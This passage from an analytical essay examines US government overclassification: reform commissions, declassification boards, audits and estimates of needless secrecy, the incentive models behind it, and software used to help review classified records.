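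The Moynihan Commission proposed a National Declassification Center, most logically within the National Archives, to coordinate the review of old records. The agencies would still control the substance of each decision and could hold back their most sensitive files. The Commission also wanted a single oversight office that was independent of the agencies that classify and could make them comply.

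Moynihan and Helms introduced the Government Secrecy Act in the Senate on 7 May 1997, and Combest and Lee Hamilton, a Democratic member of the Commission, sponsored an identical bill in the House. The Senate bill advanced at first. The Senate leaders of both parties backed it in March 1998, and the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs approved an amended version in June.

The amended bill would have let officials classify information only if the expected harm outweighed the public interest in disclosure, which is close to comparing p × H with B. It also listed criteria for judging the public interest, but it barred courts from reviewing agencies' decisions to classify or declassify. Information would come up for review after ten years and could then stay secret for another 15. At 25 years, the agency would have to release it unless there were "extraordinary circumstances".

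Relyea raised several objections to the original bill. It defined national security as "the national defense or foreign relations", which hardly limits what officials may classify. It let the President choose where to put the new centre without consulting Congress, and didn't make clear how the centre would relate to the existing oversight office. Some people also argued that the Constitution gives control of military secrets to the President as Commander in Chief. Supporters of the bill replied that Congress had already legislated on atomic secrets and intelligence sources, and that the two branches shared the power.

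In July 1998 the bill was awaiting a vote by the full Senate, but Congress never enacted it. Some of its ideas are in executive orders today, though presidents had adopted parts of them before the Commission reported.

| Proposal of 1997 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| A statute setting out the principles of classification | None; an executive order still governs |
| Weighing the public benefit before classifying | Not required |
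| Ten years, then a fresh certification | Ten years is the default, but an official can choose up to 25 at the start |
| A general limit of 30 years | A limit of 25 years for permanent records, with nine grounds for exemption |
| A National Declassification Center | Obama's 2009 order created one in the National Archives |
| One strong, independent oversight office | ISOO, inside the National Archives |

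The Commission hoped that putting time limits on classification in a statute would make them harder to remove and easier for Congress to enforce. Clinton's 1995 order already provided for automatic declassification after 25 years, five years sooner than the Commission proposed. But a president can revise an order alone, and agencies had learned to wait out orders they disliked.

### The Public Interest Declassification Board

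The Public Interest Declassification Board, which dates from 2000, has nine members. The President appoints five and congressional leaders appoint four. The Board can only advise. Its reports follow the Moynihan Commission's diagnosis fairly closely, with increasing attention to computers.

The Public Interest Declassification Board published its first major report, *Improving Declassification*, in January 2008. The report identified 15 problems in how the government releases old secrets and proposed remedies for each, according to the Board's *Recommendations and Reports*. In March 2009 the Board urged the new president, Barack Obama, to reform declassification comprehensively. The White House then asked the Board to collect the public's views on a new executive order. Its online forum drew more than 150 comments on four topics, one of which was a national declassification centre. Obama's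 order created the centre that December, almost 13 years after the Moynihan Commission proposed it.

Obama also asked the Board to design "a fundamental transformation" of the classification system. The Board published white papers for comment in 2011 and delivered *Transforming the Security Classification System* the following year. It found the system badly suited to digital records. Its 14 recommendations called for new policies on what to classify, new ways of declassifying, and much greater use of technology in both. One proposal was to cut the three levels of classification to two, but the government still has three.

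The Board's 2014 supplement advised agencies to concentrate on the historical topics of most interest to the public. This was close to what Combest had preferred in 1997, although the Board's motive was openness. In 2016 the Board published lessons from a group of technologists at 14 agencies who had been testing software for reviewing records.

By May 2020 the Board was asking for a single government-wide system that could handle digital records. In October 2023 it sent the President a letter on reforming the executive order. Neither appeal had led to a new order by late 2026.

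Individual agencies have done more. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar year 2024* (2025) describes a State Department project that uses AI to help review old diplomatic cables, because far too many come due for people to read them all. The trial began in 2022 and had processed 450,000 cables by June 2024. Two other agencies have worked on contradictory classification guides, which the Moynihan Commission complained about in 1997. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images and maps, merged 65 guides into one searchable guide and removed conflicting instructions. The Air Force built software that looks for contradictions between guides and policy.

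Speakers discussed the limits of these tools at a conference in New York that two of the Board's members attended in April 2024. At this volume, even an extremely accurate system might make thousands of mistakes a year, and the government and the public would have to tolerate some of them. Software trained on past decisions could also learn to repeat overcautious ones. It can work much faster than a person to find information that a guide lists as secret, but someone still has to decide whether the guide is right.

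The chairwoman and two other members of the Public Interest Declassification Board resigned at the end of 2024. In its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (28 May 2026), a largely new Board again named overclassification and inconsistent standards as its main concerns. It warned that overclassification slows the sharing of intelligence about China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It called for a modern, centralised way of managing classified records and for stable funding for itself. Members of Congress had begun asking it to review specific records, and it expected to send its recommendations to the President during 2026.

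### The 9/11 Commission's records

The Board pressed hardest for the release of records from the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001. One is a summary, about 7,000 words long, of what the President's Daily Brief reported on al-Qaeda, Osama bin Laden and Afghanistan in the three years before the attacks. The Brief is the intelligence digest that the President receives each morning. The other is a set of seventeen interview transcripts, including interviews with the President and Vice President, senior security officials and outside experts. Both were still classified when the Board reported in May 2026.

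Much of the 9/11 Commission's other material is public, including summaries of interviews with officials, businesspeople and scholars, which the National Archives has posted. The commission wanted these two sets of records released too. The Public Interest Declassification Board said that keeping them secret more than two decades later raised serious concerns about accountability and public trust. The Board planned a public meeting at the Capitol for October 2025, postponed it because of the government shutdown, and held it on 14 January 2026.

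There may be good reasons to protect parts of these records. The daily briefs draw on informants and intercepted messages, and a careful reader can sometimes work out the source from the content. An informant who reported on al-Qaeda in 1999 may still be alive, or have relatives in Afghanistan. These reasons would justify blacking out names, dates and certain passages, but probably not withholding all seventeen transcripts in full, unless almost every page reveals a source.

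The Board presented the delay as a symptom of wider failings in declassification, and as a reason to modernise the process and fund it properly. That seems right for the State Department's cables but less convincing for this summary. A shortage of reviewers or software is unlikely to have kept it secret since 2004, since most people could read its 7,000 words in half an hour. More probably, one of the agencies whose information appears in it has refused to agree to its release, or nobody with enough authority has made the agencies decide. In either case the remedy is a decision by the President, whom the Board can only advise.

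The 9/11 Commission finished its work in 2004. If the general 25-year rule applies to its records, the last of them should be declassified automatically on 31 December 2029, although agencies may ask for exemptions.

The summary also shows how secrecy meant to protect one thing can hide another. Governments usually keep intelligence reports secret to hide how they learned something. In this case, the same secrecy keeps the public from reading a full account of what the government told the president about a danger before nearly three thousand people died. The Moynihan Commission described this problem in 1997, noting that historians and the public rarely care how an agency collected information and want to know "how it was used and what decisions it informed".

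### How much the agreement is worth

The Pentagon committee of 1956, the first statutory commission in 1957, a second Pentagon panel in 1985, the Moynihan Commission and the Public Interest Declassification Board all concluded that the government classifies too much. Many of the people who reached this conclusion had little to gain from it. A retired general chaired the 1985 panel, and John Deutch of the Moynihan Commission had been Director of Central Intelligence until shortly before the commission reported. Combest, who wanted the system to lean towards secrecy, signed the same finding as Moynihan. These people had seen classified files that outside critics had not, so their agreement is good evidence that overclassification is common.

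The reviews' agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the five had been independent. Each panel read its predecessors' reports, and the panels often relied on the same officials. The director of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) addressed the Moynihan Commission at its early meetings, and a later ISOO director runs the Public Interest Declassification Board's staff. The panels' instructions also made them less likely to report that the volume of classified information was about right. Congress told the Moynihan Commission to recommend ways to reduce that volume, and told the Board to promote the fullest possible public access.

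None of these reviews measured how much classification was unnecessary. That would require a random sample of classified documents, with several qualified people separately judging each one against a fixed standard. The Moynihan Commission's examples came from what its staff happened to see on visits. The family-day memo proves that silly markings existed, but not how common they were. The Commission thought that attempts to put a precise number on unnecessary classification "may be futile" and would do little to explain its causes. Not everyone in the government agreed with the Commission's diagnosis. The Pentagon's inspector general concluded in 1995 that the department's classification process was "fundamentally sound".

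The reviews agreed on the problem but not on the remedy. A joint panel on defence and intelligence security proposed a single level of classification in 1994, and the Board proposed two in 2012, but the Moynihan Commission found no evidence that changing the number of levels would reduce secrecy. Congress and successive presidents never tried the main proposal, a statute requiring officials to weigh the public interest before they classify anything, so the long run of reviews doesn't prove that reform is hopeless.

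The reviews covered scope expansion least, since they mostly examined whether particular documents were too secret or had stayed secret too long. The Moynihan Commission wrote that officials used classification "too often to deny the public an understanding of the policymaking process", which is close to saying that secrecy had spread from weapons and sources to decisions about them. But the Commission offered little evidence for this beyond the logistics files, the history of VENONA and its members' own experience.

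## How much is overclassified

Estimates of the share of classified information that does not need to be secret range from under 2 per cent to 90 per cent. People who checked documents against the standards in the executive order on classification mostly found low rates, while officials who judged whether the secrets they had read were worth keeping gave much higher estimates. Neither group worked from a random sample of everything the government classifies.

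### Officials' estimates

The figure of 90 per cent has several separate origins. Goitein (2023), a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Senate that a 1970 task force of Pentagon science advisers had concluded that the government could "profitably" cut the volume of classified scientific and technical information by perhaps as much as 90 per cent. The Moynihan Commission cited a 1985 study in which the staff of two House subcommittees proposed a stricter system that would exclude about nine-tenths of classified information. It also cited a 1991 book in which Rodney McDaniel, a former executive secretary of Reagan's National Security Council, estimated that only ten per cent of classification was for the "legitimate protection of secrets".

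The task force was judging whether secrecy about science did more good than harm, and the House staff were describing the effect of rules that did not exist. McDaniel was describing the system he had worked in, but the Commission reported no count or sample to support his figure.

The Moynihan Commission printed the rival estimates together and endorsed none of them, although Blanton (2016), the director of the National Security Archive, told a House committee that it had given McDaniel's figure far more credence than the 5 to 10 per cent it heard from insiders. The low estimate came from Steven Garfinkel, the director of ISOO. In 1982 he said that about 5 per cent of the documents his office reviewed clearly did not merit classification, and in 1996 he put the problem at between 5 and 10 per cent "at most". Garfinkel could draw on inspections, but his office also oversaw the system he was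 describing.

Blanton prefers the estimate of Thomas Kean, who chaired the 9/11 Commission and said in 2004 that three-quarters of the classified material he had read should not have been secret. Blanton applies this estimate to very current information, but Kean was reading about the attacks nearly three years afterwards, when some of the material may have lost its sensitivity.

The estimate of one half comes from a congressional hearing in August 2004. Christopher Shays, the Republican congressman who chaired it, asked each witness whether overclassification was closer to 10 per cent or 90 per cent. Carol Haave, a deputy under secretary of defense, first said she did not know. When Shays pressed her, she replied, "How about if I say 50/50?" Blanton and Harper (2023) later told the Senate that, by her account, half of the secrecy was overdone. This overstates her estimate, because according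 to GAO's *Managing Sensitive Information*, a report by Congress's auditors, her half included documents marked Top Secret that should have been Secret, which would have stayed closed to the public anyway.

William Leonard, who by then ran ISOO, gave the most careful answer. He said officials were increasingly classifying information in clear violation of the order, but he did not say how much. He estimated that more than half of classified information might meet the legal criteria and still not be worth classifying, because secrecy did more harm than good. That judgment compares p × H with B. Leonard had over 30 years of experience in security and counterintelligence, and he based his estimate on disputed cases that had come before the appeals panel, ISCAP.

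Another witness, William Crowell, had taken part in the Moynihan Commission's work and declined to give a single number. He thought that officials classified advanced technology and weapons fairly accurately at first, with perhaps 10 per cent too much, but that the excess rose closer to 90 per cent as the technology aged and stayed classified. For intelligence sources and methods, he thought about 80 per cent of the initial decisions were right. He said officials overclassified analysts' conclusions "quite heavily" because they feared that a conclusion would reveal its source. Crowell offered no data either, but his answer is more useful than the single percentages because it estimates how overclassification varies with the age and type of information.

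### Audits

Auditors at least looked at documents one by one, but their results depend heavily on which documents they chose and what they counted as an error.

| Audit | Documents | Classification wrong or doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| ISOO, two military commands, 1991 | 1,461 | None |
| ISOO, 1992 | Nearly 11,000 | 1.5% wrong, another 1.7% questionable |
| GAO, five Pentagon offices, 2006 | 111 | 26% |
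| ISOO, records withdrawn at the National Archives, 2006 | A sample | 36% |
| Defense inspector general, 2013 | 220 | About 10% |
| Energy inspector general, 2016 | 232 | 7% |
| Transportation inspector general, 2016 | 70 | An estimated 3.5% and 7.5% in two parts of the department |

ISOO's *1991 Annual Report* praised the two commands, one of which ran American forces in the Middle East and the other special operations. Their near-zero rates are hard to trust, because an inspector visiting for a few days can see that a document repeats something from a classification guide but is poorly placed to dispute the guide. In the jammer programme, such an inspector would approve the classification of every paper that mentioned the rain, whether or not the rain finding deserved to be secret.

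The two highest rates have the opposite weakness. GAO did not choose its 111 documents at random, so its rate of 26 per cent applies only to them. The 2006 ISOO audit covered old records that agencies had pulled from the shelves of the National Archives to close them again. Leonard said that even trained classifiers with the latest guides "got it clearly right only 64% of the time", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Archive Audit Suggests Overclassification is Rampant*. A high error rate among such records reveals little about how often new documents are overclassified.

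The 2010 Act on overclassification led to the widest set of audits. The *Summary Report of Inspectors General Efforts* (2019), from the inspectors general's council, CIGIE, covers 13 departments and agencies, but not the CIA. The inspectors read 3,797 documents and e-mails in two rounds, in 2013 and 2016. They found an error of some kind in 70 per cent of the Pentagon's documents, every Pentagon e-mail they checked in 2013, and 90 per cent of 108 sampled Treasury decisions.

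Most of these were errors of form, such as a missing name, a paragraph without its own marking, or a reference to an executive order that was no longer in force. A document can have all three and still contain a real secret. The Federation of American Scientists complained that the Pentagon's inspector general had examined how staff classified information and largely ignored what they classified and why. It is therefore a mistake to cite the 70 per cent as a rate of overclassification. The comparable figure is 23 documents out of 220, though that includes some with other classification mistakes.

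Some of the inspectors' findings point to excess. At the Department of Energy they found 17 overclassified documents and no underclassified ones. Carelessness alone should produce mistakes in both directions, although the inspectors were reading classified documents and so could not have caught secrets left unmarked. They had also found that one of the department's e-mail systems stamped every message with the highest marking it allowed, whatever the message contained. At the Pentagon, 60 per cent of 129 staff who classify derivatively said they had seen similar information marked at different levels.

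### Appeals and reviews

Blanton and Harper report that ISCAP has ruled for declassification more than 75 per cent of the time since 1996, and 93 per cent in the latest year with data. They call this the level of overclassification.

The rate at which an appeals panel overrules an agency can be much higher than the rate of overclassification, because the people who appeal choose which documents to request. Suppose the Air Force holds 10,000 old reports on jammers, of which 500, or 5 per cent, no longer need to be secret. A historian who knows the field asks for 40 that sound harmless. The Air Force refuses them all, and on appeal the panel releases 30. The panel has overruled the Air Force on 75 per cent of the reports requested, although only 5 per cent of all the reports are overclassified.

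Few people file appeals. LLRX, an online journal of legal research, counted 1,195 pending appeals in the panel's 2024 log. Two people had filed 58 per cent of them, with 424 from a retired Air Force officer and 269 from a historian at the National Security Archive. Most appellants are historians and researchers, because an appeal can take more than a decade and few journalists can wait that long. They mostly want old records, which are the most likely to no longer need to be secret.

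The panel's rate also includes documents that it released only in part. Some requesters turn to the panel after an agency has failed to answer, so some of its rulings do not overturn a refusal. But the rate is lower than it would otherwise be because many of the easiest cases never reach the panel. ISOO's *2017 Report to the President* estimates that agencies released the document in whole or in part in 91 per cent of the review requests they completed that year.

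The panel's record is still good evidence about the overclassification of old documents. Its members come from the departments that classify documents, and in most cases they have judged that another department was withholding too much. But the panel handles few cases. It had a backlog of 1,317 cases in early 2023, and agencies seldom apply its rulings to similar documents.

Employees who challenge a classification marking usually lose. ISOO counted 721 formal challenges in 2017. Agencies upheld the marking in 88 per cent of them and changed it in 8 per cent. The Pentagon accounted for 677 of the challenges and the six main intelligence agencies for three. Each agency handles internal challenges through its own procedures, while officials from several departments rule on outside appeals, which often concern much older papers. Either difference could explain much of the gap between 8 per cent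 for internal challenges and 75 per cent for outside appeals.

In routine reviews under the 25-year rule, agencies examined 83 million pages in 2017 and declassified 55 per cent. Some of the other 45 per cent did not need protection, because many reviewers either release or withhold a whole document, and can withhold it over a single classified word. ISOO thought reviewers were correctly following guidance that was far too cautious.

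The release rate for records around 50 years old fell from 79 per cent to 35 per cent in one year. ISOO blamed lawsuits over public records requests, which had drawn away staff and money. Yet Garfinkel said in 1996 that when his office reviewed material at least 40 years old, it declassified "far more than 99 percent of it". The pages in the 2017 figure were a more sensitive group, because agencies had already exempted them once. But that cannot explain such a fall in one year, so release rates must depend a good deal on who is reviewing and how much time they have.

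The same reviewer can make inconsistent decisions about the same document. Blanton describes a White House e-mail to Colin Powell, then deputy national security adviser, that one experienced reviewer censored twice in little more than a week. The reviewer blacked out the middle the first time and the top and bottom the second time. He later explained that different stories had been in the news each time.

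### Counting secrets

The most quoted numbers about government secrecy are counts of classification decisions. The table gives these counts for four years, from ISOO's *2001 Annual Report*, its *Report to the President 2003*, Price's (2017) summary in *National Archives* of the 2016 report, and the 2017 report.

| Fiscal year | Original decisions | Derivative decisions | Derivative per original |
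|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 260,678 | 32,760,209 | 126 |
| 2003 | 234,052 | 13,993,968 | 60 |
| 2016 | 39,240 | 55,206,368 | 1,407 |
| 2017 | 58,501 | 49,441,512 | 845 |

The copies in any year mostly repeat secrets from earlier years, so the ratio for 2017 does not mean that officials copied each new secret 845 times. The ratio can also change without anything becoming more or less secret, because a new classification guide can turn thousands of original decisions into derivative ones. ISOO's *FY 1987 Report to the President* recorded more than two million original decisions, about 35 times as many as in 2017. Some agencies told the Moynihan Commission that original decisions had fallen because staff were relying more on classification guides.

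The derivative count more than halved between 2001 and 2003, but secrecy is unlikely to have shrunk that much while the United States was going to war in Afghanistan and Iraq. Agencies estimate these numbers from samples, using different methods. The Federation of American Scientists (2016) reported that the State Department's survey had left out classified documents created in the Secretary's own office, and that nobody had validated the results. In 2013, ten of the 13 inspectors general found problems with the statistics their agencies sent to ISOO.

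In its next report, ISOO promised to reform how it collected the data and warned that this would take several years, but the published totals still end with 2017. Lauren Harper of the Knight First Amendment Institute wrote in September 2026 that policymakers still had no way to measure whether a reform was working, and she proposed compulsory annual audits with standard definitions.

Even an accurate count of classification decisions would not show that there was too much secrecy. Suppose 845 Air Force documents, including repair manuals, training slides and e-mails between engineers, mention how rain affects the jammer. If that finding deserves protection, so does each passage that repeats it, and if it doesn't, one bad decision has made 845 passages needlessly secret. The count is the same either way. It also rises when people write more, because every reply to a classified e-mail is another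 derivative decision.

The cost figures also don't show how much is overclassified. ISOO estimated that the government spent $18.39 billion on classification in 2017, 9 per cent more than the year before, and that contractors spent another $1.49 billion. Much of this paid for background checks, guards and secure computer systems, many of which the government would need even if it had far fewer secrets. The figures do show that unnecessary secrecy could be expensive, and that a serious attempt to measure it would cost little by comparison.

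### Can a computer tell what is secret?

Souza, Coelho and colleagues, including the historian Matthew Connelly of Columbia University, looked for a pattern in what officials classify. For *Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify State Secrets* (2016), they studied 981,083 State Department cables from the 1970s, each marked Unclassified, Limited Official Use, Confidential or Secret. Limited Official Use was a restriction without a clear definition, somewhat like today's controlled unclassified information.

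The researchers represented each cable by the word counts of its text, subject line and keywords, and by the embassy or office that sent or received it. They combined seven statistical methods to predict the cable's marking. To test the predictions, they divided the cables into three parts, trained the methods on two and tried them on the third, then repeated this until they had tried them on every part.

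The program found 90 per cent of the cables with any restriction, and about 11 per cent of those it picked out were unclassified. It did better when the researchers removed the Limited Official Use cables, correctly labelling 93 per cent of the rest as classified or unclassified. When it had to separate Secret cables from all others, it was right 97 per cent of the time but missed 38 per cent of the Secret cables. Only 6 per cent of the cables were Secret, so a program that never predicted "Secret" would have been right 94 per cent of the time.

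These results count against the claim, made by some of Hillary Clinton's defenders during the dispute over her e-mails, that classification is almost random. Diplomats in the 1970s consistently classified arms talks and military matters, and seldom marked cables about textiles or meat as Secret. But this consistency doesn't show that they classified the right cables, because the program could also have learned to predict unnecessary classification if diplomats had applied it consistently.

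Souza and colleagues looked at cables where the program disagreed with the official marking and found errors in both directions. One unclassified cable reported what a confidential informant had told American diplomats about the kidnapping of the Cypriot president's son, which experts with clearances thought would have been highly sensitive. In hundreds of other cases, a clerk had probably entered the wrong marking in the database. The researchers noted that even a seemingly absurd Secret marking, on a cable about hotel reservations in Egypt, could be justified if the booking was for a sensitive mission. They did not work out what share of all the cables was overclassified.

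The collection also has large gaps. It contains no Top Secret cables, and the government was still withholding the text of 410,539 others, many to protect personal privacy. The text of some cables had disappeared from the State Department's database, and Secret cables were more than three times as likely to be missing their text as those marked Unclassified or Limited Official Use.

### What would settle the question

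Overclassification is common enough to matter even by the lowest estimates. If ISOO's 1992 rate of 1.5 per cent had applied to the derivative classification decisions of 2017, more than 700,000 of them would have been needless. The share of decades-old documents that could safely be public is probably large, as both the appeals panel's rulings and Garfinkel's review suggest.

Probably well under half of newer documents break the executive order's rules. Most of the audits found that 10 per cent or less did, and GAO's 26 per cent came from a small, hand-picked set. Nobody knows how many new documents meet the rules but would do more good than harm if the government released them. The best-informed guess is Leonard's, at over half.

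A better study would start with a random sample, which is hard to draw because the government keeps no register of most of its classified records. The researchers would have to pick offices and computer systems at random, then documents within them. They would remove the markings and mix in unclassified papers from the same offices, so that readers could not tell which documents had been classified. The readers would need clearances and knowledge of the subject, but should not work for the agency that wrote the document. They would also need enough background to recognise when an apparently harmless detail, such as a hotel booking, is sensitive.

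Each reader would answer separately whether the document met the order's standards, at what level, and whether the harm from releasing it would outweigh the benefit. For a simple random sample of n documents in which a share r proves to be overclassified, the margin of error is about

1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n)

With a sample of 1,000 documents and an overclassification rate of 10 per cent, the margin of error is just under two percentage points either way. Sampling by office would widen it somewhat, because documents from one office tend to share a classification guide and the same mistakes. If three readers each spent half an hour on every document, they would need a total of 1,500 hours, less than one person's working year.

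Readers' mistakes could distort the result more than the sample size does. If the true rate were 5 per cent and readers misjudged one document in twenty, they would report 9.5 per cent. The study therefore has to measure how often readers disagree. Souza and colleagues wrote in 2016 that they had yet to see a controlled experiment on whether officials agree about what should be classified. The review of Clinton's e-mails came closest. Reviewers decided that 6.9 per cent of them contained classified information that she and her aides had not treated as classified. But the aides were experienced too, and nobody tested whether a second group of reviewers would have agreed.

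The readers should also record whether each secret passage concerns a technical fact, a source, or a decision by officials. Existing audits do not separate these categories, so they cannot show whether secrecy that began with a weapon has spread to decisions about it.

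## Why secrecy rules expand

Officials can classify far too much without having anything to hide. The rules usually make secrecy the safer and easier choice for the official deciding, and ordinary office routines spread it from one subject to the next. Most of the evidence comes from people who have worked inside the system, because the audits rarely recorded why an official chose a marking.

### Unequal penalties

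Goitein told the Senate that "all of the incentives push in the direction of secrecy". She said officials face harsh penalties if they fail to protect information that later proves sensitive, but nobody had ever suffered serious consequences for classifying something wrongly. In The Bulwark's *The Practical Perils of Overclassification*, a former intelligence officer admits disciplining subordinates for mishandling classified documents, even by accident, but never for overclassifying them. According to The Nation's *The Government Is Classifying Too Many Documents*, classifying by default is also easier for busy officials, who do not have to explain their thinking.

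To see the effect, compare the official's decision with the one that would be best for the country. The country should withhold information only if

p × H > B

that is, if the expected harm of release exceeds the value of disclosure. An official who thinks only of her own career will classify the information if

p × F > q × G + c

Here p is again the chance that release does harm, F is what she personally loses if it does, q is the chance that anyone punishes her for needless secrecy, G is what she loses if that happens, and c is the extra trouble of handling a secret document.

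The table applies both rules to the finding that rain weakens the jammer. All the numbers are invented.

| | The country | The official |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of release | 0.03 × $2 billion = $60 million | 0.03 × $400,000 = $12,000 |
| Expected cost of secrecy | $80 million | 0.001 × $20,000 + $500 = $520 |
| Better choice | Release | Classify |
| Risk of harm above which secrecy is better | 4% | 0.13% |

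She classifies the finding, although releasing it would leave the country $20 million better off. She doesn't count the value of disclosure, so she would make the same choice if publication were worth $80 billion.

An official who weighs only her own penalties ignores the size of the harm a release could cause, which can make her careless. A document with a one in 2,000 chance of causing a trillion dollars of damage has an expected harm of $500 million. If her own expected loss from releasing it is $200, that is too little to justify the trouble of classifying it. We should therefore expect unequal penalties to produce too much secrecy about ordinary matters and perhaps too little about rare disasters.

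Few officials are this selfish, and a conscientious one will give some weight to the public's interest. But it is much easier for her to imagine a leak inquiry than a voter or scientist who never saw the document. Disciplinary records from several agencies would show how unequal the penalties are more reliably than testimony does.

Staff also have reason to fear ignoring a marking that looks wrong. In 2010 prosecutors charged Thomas Drake, a former National Security Agency official, with unlawfully keeping classified information, including an internal e-mail headed "What a Wonderful Success!" that investigators had found in his home. The Federation of American Scientists reported that William Leonard, the former director of ISOO, called the e-mail innocuous and said it should never have been classified. The federation's *Defense, Critique of NSA Classification Action Released* reports that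 an expert for the agency maintained it was properly classified as Secret. The felony charges eventually collapsed, but few employees would want to risk prosecution over a doubtful marking.

### How one decision spreads

Derivative classification can spread a decision to classify without anyone reconsidering it, because writers take less personal risk by copying a marking than by leaving it off. A former officer recalls in The Bulwark that nearly every operations centre in Baghdad had maps showing the city's route names, which were technically classified.

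A broadly worded guide makes this worse. The jammer guide lists "loss of range in rain" as Secret, which is fairly precise. If a later edition replaced this with "performance of the jammer in service", staff would have to mark as Secret pilots' complaints, repair statistics and much of any study on whether the jammer was worth buying. The official who rewrote the entry might only have wanted to spare her staff some difficult judgments.

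Copying also affects whole documents. Suppose each source an analyst uses has a chance s of adding something classified to his briefing. If he draws on n sources, the chance that the briefing contains at least one classified item is

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

If an official writes a briefing from ten sources, each with a 10 per cent chance of containing classified material, the chance that at least one does is 65 per cent. If he copies that material, his briefing must be classified too. If his colleagues then each write a new briefing from ten like his, and also copy whatever is classified, nearly all of theirs will be classified. The calculation assumes that the sources are independent and that nobody leaves out a secret item, so the real figure should be lower. But leaving it out takes thought, and a writer has little reason to bother if all his readers have clearances.

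Corrections spread much less easily. If the Air Force decides in 2030 that the rain finding can be public, it can change one line in the guide, but the old briefings keep their markings until someone opens and reviews them.

### Cleared workplaces

Many Americans work among colleagues who all have security clearances. Hathaway (2021) reports that 4,243,937 people held one in 2019, about a third of them at the Top Secret level.

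An engineer who spends her day on a Secret network will probably do all her writing there, including a complaint about a contractor and a memo asking whether the Air Force really needs two hundred jammers, as well as her notes on a radar. To send the memo to someone outside the network, she has to get it checked and moved to another system, whereas leaving it where it is takes no effort.

Storing the memo on a secure network does not make it legally classified, and a member of the public could in principle obtain it. But hardly anyone outside knows it exists, and a cautious reviewer may hesitate to release anything from that network. Software can turn this caution into a formal marking, as the Department of Energy's automatic e-mail stamps did, though one department's system does not show how common the problem is.

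Shared workplaces help secrecy rules expand because they bring different subjects together. The memo on whether to buy the jammer has little technical content, and its author may not consider it secret, but the public cannot see it because of where she wrote it.

### What agencies gain

Agencies can also benefit from secrecy. In the classic explanation, from *Economy and Society* (1922), the German sociologist Max Weber argued that officials owe much of their power to expert knowledge and to their files. Politicians who cannot see the files have trouble challenging what officials tell them, so officials prefer a poorly informed parliament. Weber accepted that diplomats and soldiers sometimes need secrecy against rivals, but thought that officials extended it well beyond that. Weinstein's *The Cult of Secrecy* quotes Moynihan's summary of this view: "a culture of bureaucracy will always tend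 to foster a culture of secrecy".

Information is also useful in bargaining between agencies. If the Navy wants the money the Air Force plans to spend on jammers, the rain finding would help its case, so the Air Force has a reason to keep the finding inside its own programme. Truthout's *Too Many Secrets* reports that officials sometimes classify information to keep it from a competing agency. It also quotes Goitein on the prestige of a Top Secret stamp, which makes a document seem more important. Moynihan thought this prestige had distorted decisions. According to Weinstein, he noted that the planners of the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion ignored a major opinion survey showing wide support for Fidel Castro in Cuba because they gave no weight to open sources.

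In *Protecting Secrets and Reducing Secrecy*, the Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy called it a persistent problem that officials mixed secrecy for national security with secrecy that served their own power. It gave the example of the law protecting intelligence sources and methods, which officials had stretched to withhold information that revealed no particular source or method.

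Avoiding embarrassment fits easily into the model. If secrecy brings the official or her agency a benefit g, such as a grateful superior, she will classify when

p × F + g > q × G + c

With the earlier numbers, a benefit worth $1,000 to her would be enough to make her classify the information even if releasing it could do no harm. The executive order forbids classifying for this reason, but she is least likely to write down this part of the sum, g.

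These motives are hard to prove, and they don't explain some of the silliest secrecy. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission from 1961 to 1971, had his private journal cleared almost without deletions before he left. When he got it back from the Department of Energy's reviewers several years later, they had cut many passages, including public information and an account of taking his children trick-or-treating. An agency gains no power by hiding such an account, so it seems more likely that reviewers feared releasing the wrong thing or applied a classification guide without thinking.

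### When one safeguard is weak

The Moynihan Commission said government secrecy rests on three safeguards: rules for classifying and physically guarding information, checks on the people who see it, and punishment for those who break the rules. If one is weak, officials may "compensate" by stretching the others. An agency that cannot find or punish the person who leaked a report can classify more of the next one or let fewer people read it.

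Classifying more information in response to leaks can lead to more leaks. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, prosecutors have typically been wary of using the spying laws against journalists' sources, partly because so much information is classified. For most of the twentieth century, they won only one such case. So overclassification discourages prosecution, weak enforcement encourages leaks, and leaks give agencies a reason to classify more. The Commission quoted the philosopher Sissela Bok, who thought that secrecy and leaking increase each other in roughly this way.

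If this account is right, tougher enforcement should let agencies relax their other rules. Under the model of unequal penalties, however, a crackdown on leaks may also frighten the people who decide what to classify, leading them to classify more. Hathaway's proposed reforms include less criminalisation, which suggests she expects severe penalties to make matters worse. Prosecutors have pursued leakers more readily since about 2010, but the government's counts of classification decisions are too poor to show whether agencies relaxed or tightened their rules in response. The Commission offered the compensation mechanism as a plausible tendency and did not test it.

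### Secrecy without classification

Restrictions can also spread outside the classification system. For a long time, officials who could not or did not want to meet the conditions for classifying a document could restrict it with some other label. In 1971 a House subcommittee found 62 markings that agencies used to restrict unclassified information. No statute or executive order expressly authorised them. The Moynihan Commission still found more than 50 in 1997, and concluded that in most respects little had changed.

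Controlled unclassified information, the category Obama created to replace these labels, covers dozens of subjects. *Pentagon seeks extraordinary new power to evade transparency*, from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, lists water assessments, campaign funds and agencies' replies to congressional inquiries among them.

On 25 June 2026 the Department of Defense asked Congress to make such records easier to withhold, because the marking alone is not a ground for refusing a public request. Its draft, *Treatment Under Freedom of Information Act*, would let the Secretary of Defense withhold controlled information on two conditions. The information would have to reveal a weakness that, if exploited, would probably significantly disrupt or damage the department's operations or protected programmes. The Secretary would also have to determine in writing that the public interest in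 disclosure did not outweigh the harm. This resembles comparing p × H with B, except that the Secretary would count only harm to the department and could withhold the information if the harm and the public interest were equal.

The Secretary could designate information while staff were still writing it. State and local governments that received the information could not release it, even if their own laws required them to. The department would have to give its reasons to anyone who asked.

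Greg Williams of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, asked why the department would not simply classify information that threatened national security, in a remark that the Fort Worth Star-Telegram reprinted. One reasonable answer is that a repair manual revealing a ship's weak point has to reach mechanics who have no clearance, and classifying it would keep it from them. The Reporters Committee suspects that the department also prefers the new label because it would be exempt from the ban on hiding embarrassment and the rules on declassification over time.

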